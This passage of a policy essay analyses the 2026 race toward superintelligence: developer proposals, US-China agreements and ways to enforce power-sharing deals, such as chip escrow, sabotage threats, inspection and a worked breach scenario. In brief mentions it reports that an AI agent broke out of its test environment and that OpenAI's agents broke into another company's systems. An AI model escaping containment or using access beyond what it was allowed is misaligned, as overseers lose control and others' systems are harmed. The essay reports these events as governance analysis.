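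Anthropic has also asked Congress for outside enforcement, through a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that rules like these would burden newer developers and let established companies capture the regulator. Their companies have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, but the objection also applies to a standards body founded by three of the leading developers. Rules written by the leaders could make the race safer but also make it harder for others to catch up.

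### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 30 November, he and Brockman made a more specific public proposal, asking AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people.

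According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman did not suggest where to set that threshold, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to one that didn't.

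They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a sentence. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that no developer could go below without proving it had safeguards.

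Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed using perplexity a week earlier and published the company's own scores. He thinks companies can game ordinary benchmarks too easily. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, replied that they could game perplexity too, and that it doesn't track a model's full range of abilities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). He also warned that developers might put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as carrying out long tasks. A company could then stop at the agreed score and still make its models more capable. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once. Amodei nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's release as a step towards a common yardstick, and Anthropic later shared some information about its own scores.

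Agreeing on a measure would still be much easier than agreeing on a limit. OpenAI's limit would also apply to AI's lead over people, not to one company's lead over another. If two companies reached a threshold at the same time and one proved its safeguards a year before the other, it could start towards the next threshold alone. The proposal would protect the losers only if the limit were low enough to stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage and every serious competitor obeyed it, including those in China.

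In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Its new proposal asks every developer to accept the same restriction, and the company has given some evidence that it is willing to lose ground to competitors for the sake of safety. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that an AI agent broke out of its test environment, and that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki believes other laboratories also want to slow down, but that a laboratory that slowed down alone would risk leaving the technology's future to those that didn't.

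### The Washington and Shenzhen meetings

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on less ambitious measures. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a promise to hold the next exchange by November. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

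Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other. If the two sides can settle this, the channel could be valuable even between enemies. A government whose AI system attacks a foreign network by accident wants the other government to know it was unintended. Even a country that had pulled far ahead would want to avoid a war started by mistake, so it would have reason to keep using the channel. This makes the arrangement nearly self-enforcing, but it would not restrain a winner who attacks on purpose.

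Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

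The new understanding covers far more but is much vaguer. A commander is involved in a strike whether they approve each target or approve a list of a thousand targets the day before. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Each government would also find it very hard to see what happened inside the other's chain of command. The rule also doesn't limit how powerful a country's military AI can be.

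Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the military understanding. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that this was unrelated to keeping people involved in military operations. Trump and Xi still have tariffs to settle and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

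| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of measure | What it would give the losers of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Exchange of information | Notice of some accidents |
| People involved in major military action | Agreed, by Bessent's account | Rule of conduct | A person involved in any decision to attack them |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Rule of conduct and exchange of information | Perhaps a more careful winner |
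| Publication of perplexity scores | Begun by OpenAI, with some information from Anthropic | Exchange of information | Nothing |
| Shared limits on superintelligence | Proposed by OpenAI | Limit on capability | Nothing, unless the limit stops anyone from winning |
| International inspection agency | Favoured by Altman | Rule of conduct, possibly with limits on capability | Nothing directly |
| Merger of laboratories | Discussed inside OpenAI | Division of power | A share of control, on terms still to be negotiated |
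| Chip restrictions | Imposed by the United States | Limit on a rival's capability | Nothing |

A promise counts as a power-sharing commitment only if it specifies what the others will get after someone wins. For example, a company might promise its two closest competitors seats on its board and a veto over military uses of its models, or a state might promise a rival access to its best systems within six months. Only the merger could lead to such an arrangement, and no company has promised to merge.

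### Developers who fear losing

Insurance theory should apply well to the developers. Altman's remark that OpenAI must not fall behind suggests he thinks it could. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports his worry that a few powerful companies could control AI, which many people took as a reference to Amodei. Both fears should make a guaranteed share of power attractive, but OpenAI has instead asked for limits on capability.

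A promise to share would make those limits easier to accept. Suppose, using Forethought's prize of 10,000 units and logarithmic utility, that three American developers and one outsider each have a 25 percent chance of winning. If the three Americans slow down together, the outsider's chance rises. If the winner still keeps everything, slowing down leaves each of them worse off, leaving aside the lower risk of an accident. But if they have also promised to split the prize equally among themselves, each does better than by racing, as long as the outsider's chance stays below about 72 percent. The result depends on risk aversion and assumes that the winner would keep its word.

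OpenAI seems to rely on competition for protection instead. In the November proposal, it argued that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. Brockman made much the same argument in 2016. Competition may well protect a company that falls slightly behind, but that protection ends if one developer wins outright, which is when the others would need it most.

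American courts are usually hostile to agreements between competitors to restrict output or divide profits, but more tolerant of joint safety standards, so founding a standards body also carries less legal risk than agreeing to share the gains from AI. A binding agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop at the same threshold would carry a serious legal risk unless the government approved it. Competition law may explain why the companies' most advanced joint project is about testing. It doesn't explain why they haven't publicly asked for permission to share more, and it doesn't affect what Washington and Beijing offer each other.

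Fear of catastrophe explains OpenAI's proposal better than a wish to insure itself against losing the race. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That fear is a reason to limit every developer, but not to share the power that winning would bring. The proposal might also suit a company that needed time to catch up, since a common limit holds back whoever is ahead. It would be easier to tell whether OpenAI was acting from fear or from a need to catch up if it offered to accept a limit while it was clearly ahead.

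### Why Washington and Beijing have not offered more

Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind", apparently referring to its chips, and American officials may be so confident of winning that they see no reason to share. In Forethought's model, however, confidence alone should still lead to an offer, though an unequal one. Suppose American officials put their chance of winning at 99 percent and Chinese officials put their own at 50 percent. With logarithmic utility, the United States would want at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units and China only 100, which leaves 780 to divide. With square-root utility, which implies more tolerance for risk, they would want about 9,800 and 2,550. That is more than the total, so no deal would be possible. Overconfidence can therefore prevent a bargain, but mainly between governments that are willing to take large risks.

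American officials may also doubt that the race has a final winner. Bessent spoke of maintaining a lead, as if the competition would continue indefinitely, and a government that expects this has no need to insure against permanent defeat. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A leader who expects AI to be an ordinary technology will probably doubt both that it will escape human control and that it could give one country overwhelming power, though it is possible to doubt the first and still believe the second.

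Distrust would be a major obstacle even if both governments took the prospect of decisive advantage seriously. They have not explained how either could verify the other's promise to keep people involved in military operations, and a promise to share control after winning would require much more trust. The chip restrictions could deepen that distrust, because China could reasonably take them as evidence that the United States intends to win outright. They may also improve the American bargaining position. In Forethought's model, raising the American chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent raises the least the United States would accept from 1,585 units to 3,981.

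Domestic politics makes a generous offer even harder. The Trump administration could not agree on an order giving the federal government oversight of AI testing, and Bessent has acknowledged differences with the Commerce Department over chips. An administration this divided would struggle to agree to give China a veto over American AI. Congress would probably object too, as it did in 1947 when it learned that Britain had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb.

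China's position is harder to explain with insurance theory. If its leaders thought they were losing a race that would end in permanent American dominance, they should be offering generous terms now, before their bargaining position worsens. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can still buy, because China is trying to build its own. He has an interest in making American restrictions look harmless, but if he is right, Beijing may be making the same bet as the Soviet Union in 1946, that it can catch up and bargain later as an equal.

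## Ways to enforce a sharing agreement on advanced AI

Beijing may be betting that it can catch up, but a government that doubted its chances would want more than a promise from the likely winner. Researchers have proposed several ways to enforce such a promise. Most either penalize the leader for breaking it or give the losing side a way to stop the leader before it wins.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They want to keep a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gains that advantage. This promise is smaller than a commitment to share power, because it would guarantee the loser's survival but no votes or resources. A mechanism too weak to enforce this promise could hardly make a winner share power.

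A sharing agreement may be hard to enforce for two reasons. First, the balance of power may shift, so that a penalty that looks severe today seems trivial to a winner whose AI has made it far richer. Second, intentions may change, either because the leaders who made the promise leave office or because they want more as dominance comes within reach.

### Paying for a promise

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a loss to back it, which scholars of international relations call costly signalling. The four kinds of signal differ in when the state takes the loss and whether keeping the promise reduces it.

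| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise lower the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets some or all of the cost back | Assets left with a third party, which returns them if the state keeps its word |

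A rival can't use sunk or installment costs here to tell whether a state is restrained or aggressive, because an aggressive state would incur them too. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, since it expects to exploit its advantage later.

The other two kinds change what a winner gains by breaking its word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments have little leverage over a country that no longer needs them. A material penalty avoids both problems if it is large enough. In Patell and Guest's model, it must at least equal what an aggressive winner would gain by breaking the agreement. To use invented figures, if the United States would gain $400 billion by breaking its promise but forfeit $500 billion, it would keep the promise. If AI raised the gain to $50 trillion, the same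 penalty would be only 1 percent of the gain and no longer enough to deter it.

In the model, the possibility that intentions will change can also cause a war. If the rival would lose 30 by fighting early and 100 by being trampled, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most 30 percent. So even if the present government means to keep its promise, the rival will fight if it sees a 40 percent chance that a later government will want to trample it.

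### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

That example assumes the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would also doubt whether such an advantage was possible and whether the United States would gain it. Patell and Guest think these doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate, because the United States only has to keep the rival from becoming fearful enough to start a war.

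Suppose the rival will attack if it thinks the risk of being trampled is above 30 percent. It sees a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it to trample others. The overall risk is about 34 percent, so the rival attacks. If American measures lower the last figure to 50 percent, the risk falls to 28 percent and the rival waits. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the last figure would have to fall to 30 percent. A rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs reassurance only until then.

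This helps to keep the peace during a race, but by the time a winner has to keep its word, the uncertainty has gone.

### Rules for governments and their AI

Some of the proposed measures need no new technology. The American government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep talking to its rivals. Private assurances are easy to give insincerely, so they prove little, but regular talks might show a rival whether American intentions were changing. Congress could demand more information about the most secret weapons programmes. But if it announced special rules for AI weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

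Congress could also insist on a say before the president launches a first strike, though the wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Under existing law on covert action, the president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight members of Congress, or explain afterwards why he gave no notice. These rules might slow down a president who still needed Congress, but he could ignore them if he controlled overwhelming force, and a friendly majority could repeal them.

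The government could also add a rule about respecting other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. It could require audits whenever anyone removed the rule. This would bind a winner only if developers could reliably make AI follow its specification, which they can't, and the winner couldn't retrain the model.

Patell and Guest call measures that remove an option entirely "foreclosure guarantees". For example, American AI might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to do so even if the government asked. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear, but it would have to check every advanced system it knew about and be convinced that no secret ones existed. AI that did only permitted research might still discover something that people could turn into a weapon. A well-behaved system might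 also help build a successor without the same limits. Designers could require each generation to pass its limits on to the next, but then nobody could correct a mistake in those limits.

A more speculative guarantee uses "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters another country's airspace. Such weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, and their sensors would have to be impossible for either side to fool. A leader could get around this restriction by faking an attack on itself or by secretly building ordinary weapons.

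### Chips held abroad and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, an owner leaves valuable assets with a third party, which keeps them if the owner breaks a promise. Money works badly because the third party would eventually return it, and the owner could then cheat without losing it. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. The chips could stay there indefinitely because American companies could keep using them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

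The host would need the independence and the nerve to act within hours. A leader could take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its main victim at once. It could also build so many chips at home that it no longer cared about those abroad.

Automatic degradation takes the decision to disable data centres away from the country that hosts them. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, a switch would cut the power to important American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly, since a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A power switch would be much more dangerous, because an enemy could forge evidence of an American strike and leave the United States defenceless. An override would reduce that danger but would also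 let a winner escape the agreement. A leading country could also build new systems that the switch did not control.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these speculative measures today and are not sure that it should. Layering many imperfect measures is sensible when a rival's fears are moderate, but adding more weak measures would achieve little against a winner that could defeat all of them together.

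### Growing in step

Two powers could prevent either from winning, so that neither has to rely on a winner's promise to share. Under Forethought's plan, they would grow in proportion to each other and enforce this with small acts of retaliation. Each might also keep a way to disable the other's AI, though using it would mean losing its own. A cheater would then need a larger lead before it could safely abandon the agreement.

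The main danger is a project that grows undetected. Suppose the honest side's capabilities double every six months, as agreed, while the other side's secretly double every three. The cheater has twice its rival's capabilities after six months and four times after a year. A yearly inspection might come too late for a small retaliation to restore the balance.

Forethought also considers agreeing in stages. The first treaty might cover only resources that would be useful within 20 years and commit both sides to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. The review provision may have made it possible for them to sign. Intelsat's members also postponed their hardest disputes.

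A leader can legally escape a staged agreement by waiting for it to expire. In Forethought's model, if one side's chance of winning had fallen from 50 to 5 percent by the time of the new talks, its share would drop from half to under a fifth, even if the two sides still split the surplus evenly. Both sides therefore have reason to race as the expiry date approaches. If they foresee this, the first agreement may collapse well before it expires.

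### AI systems and joint projects as enforcers

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would no longer do the victim any good. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was designed to address this problem by launching nuclear missiles even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. A state could use an AI system to carry out the same kind of commitment more precisely, answering a small violation with a small response. A state could also bind itself by giving an AI system the power to damage the state's own assets if the state broke the agreement.

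The other side would need to know what the system would really do and that its owner could not replace it. Forethought points out that this brings back the original observation problem, since a hidden instruction may be as hard to find as a hidden data centre. Both governments would also have to trust an AI with weapons, which is hard to ask of them after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026.

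To enforce an agreement, the United States and China could build a third military force, controlled by AI and strong enough to deter either of them. Human governments have never managed this, because whoever captured such a force could rule everyone. Forethought hopes that an AI designed by both sides could resist tampering and be easy to check. The force would also have to stay stronger than the leading country, so someone would have to keep upgrading it, and whoever controlled the upgrades might end up controlling the force. The leading country could escape the agreement by becoming stronger than the force or by planting a hidden flaw while helping to build it.

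The rivals could also merge some of their functions until neither could manage without the other, as the European Union's members did with trade policy and, in most cases, their currencies. Forethought cites a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that the major powers develop frontier AI together. Unlike the other mechanisms, joint development gives the weaker partner the technology before anyone has won. If one partner left with a copy of the model, the other would still have one. This protection fails if one partner controls the chips or secretly uses the joint model to build a better one of its own.

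### Threats of sabotage

The weaker side could also threaten to wreck the leader's project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would disable the rival's project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, with missiles. Knowing this, neither side would try to win outright. The threat could support a sharing agreement, because it lets the weaker side punish cheating while it still has some power.

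It depends on each side seeing how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt this:

- Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter just as much. American officials said that the capabilities of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it.
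- Many laboratories work at many sites, and each one needs watching.
- The spying itself could provoke a conflict, partly because a government that can see a rival's progress can also steal it.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real attempts to break away were rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is trying to break away, and that spies would detect 80 percent of real attempts but would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was no attempt. Only about 30 percent of their alarms would be real. A state that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that wasn't trying to break away, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late to stop a real attempt.

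Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that states would carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that they would have no clear threshold for when to try. A side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could also block the attack, so the threat is weakest against a leader that moves quickly.

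He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that lets one country dominate the rest. If he is right, a laggard will usually have time to respond, and a power-sharing commitment is much less necessary. But if progress is sudden, the promise not to attack would protect the leader during the weeks when the laggard most needed to stop it.

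### Checking the chips

Governments might avoid some false alarms by checking each other's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Its inspection system could also support a sharing agreement, though the treaty itself is not one.

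Within 120 days, each country would have to gather its AI chips into declared facilities, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could also rerun a company's declared work to see whether they got the same result. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

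The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some well-known models had needed by 2025. The time a cheater would need depends on how many chips it could hide.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the banned level | Best ways to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, power use and sales records |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Satellites, power use and sales records |
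| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records and informants |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records and informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records and informants |

Large clusters are faster than small ones but harder to hide. Better algorithms would make small clusters more useful for secret training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 16 chips two years would take them only 27 days three years later. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

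A sharing agreement would be harder to verify than a halt because it would let development continue. Inspectors would also have to check how existing models were being used, since a leader might use them to design weapons or better AI. AI developers already use their models to speed up their own research. Scher and colleagues consider checking how models are used much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

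Gathering chips in declared places also makes them easier to attack. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a country has less reason to cheat if it knows others can quickly disable its chips. But gathering chips conflicts with Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse them, and the rival that felt more exposed would probably prefer Mazarr's plan.

### An agreement and a breach

Suppose the two leading AI powers agree to train large models only in jointly inspected data centres, and to give each other a copy of every model they train there. They adopt the inspection rules and deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft. Each also keeps 50,000 chips in a neutral country as collateral.

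The leader then discovers a training method that needs only a third of the usual computation. It secretly tests the method on 1,000 undeclared chips and plans to use it later on 100,000 declared chips at home. Assume that a model trained on the declared chips with 10^26 operations would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

| Days since the secret test began | What happens | What the laggard knows | What the laggard can still do |
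|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test starts in a converted warehouse | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | A technician tells the laggard's embassy | One person's story | Demand an explanation, request an inspection or attack the warehouse |
| 9 | The leader answers, on the last permitted day, that the site forecasts the weather | Two conflicting stories | The same, with less time |
| 12 | The test succeeds | No more than before | The same, but too late to stop the test |
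| 13 | The leader expels the inspectors and starts the large run | That the leader has broken the agreement | Destroy the chips held abroad, race or attack the data centre |
| 25 | The large run finishes | That it has probably lost | Rely on any automatic penalty that still works |

An early inspection would have been the laggard's best chance. Under the draft, inspectors can enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, so they could have arrived on day 5. But the executive council must make that decision by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so the accused country can block the inspection. Bernard Baruch tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by proposing to remove the veto over punishments for atomic violations. A refusal would be suspicious, but a government might also refuse in order to protect an ordinary military secret.

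The draft would let the laggard attack the warehouse without the council's prior approval, but only as a last resort and on credible evidence. On day 4, the laggard's only evidence is one technician's account, and if that account is false, the attack would hit a weather centre.

By day 13 there is no doubt, but the remaining options are worse. The neutral country can destroy the leader's 50,000 chips, which would be expensive for the leader but would not slow the run at home. The laggard can start its own large run, but with the same number of chips and the old method, it would need 35 days and finish on day 48, more than three weeks after the leader. The laggard can also attack the data centre and risk a war against a country that does not yet have overwhelming power.

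Scher and colleagues mention another option, although they left it out of their draft. Each country could install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips. If the switches still worked on day 13, the laggard could stop the run without firing a missile. The leader would have a strong reason to disable them before expelling the inspectors, so the laggard would need to treat any tampering as a breach and use the remaining switches at once. It would also have to be confident that the apparent tampering was not a technical fault.
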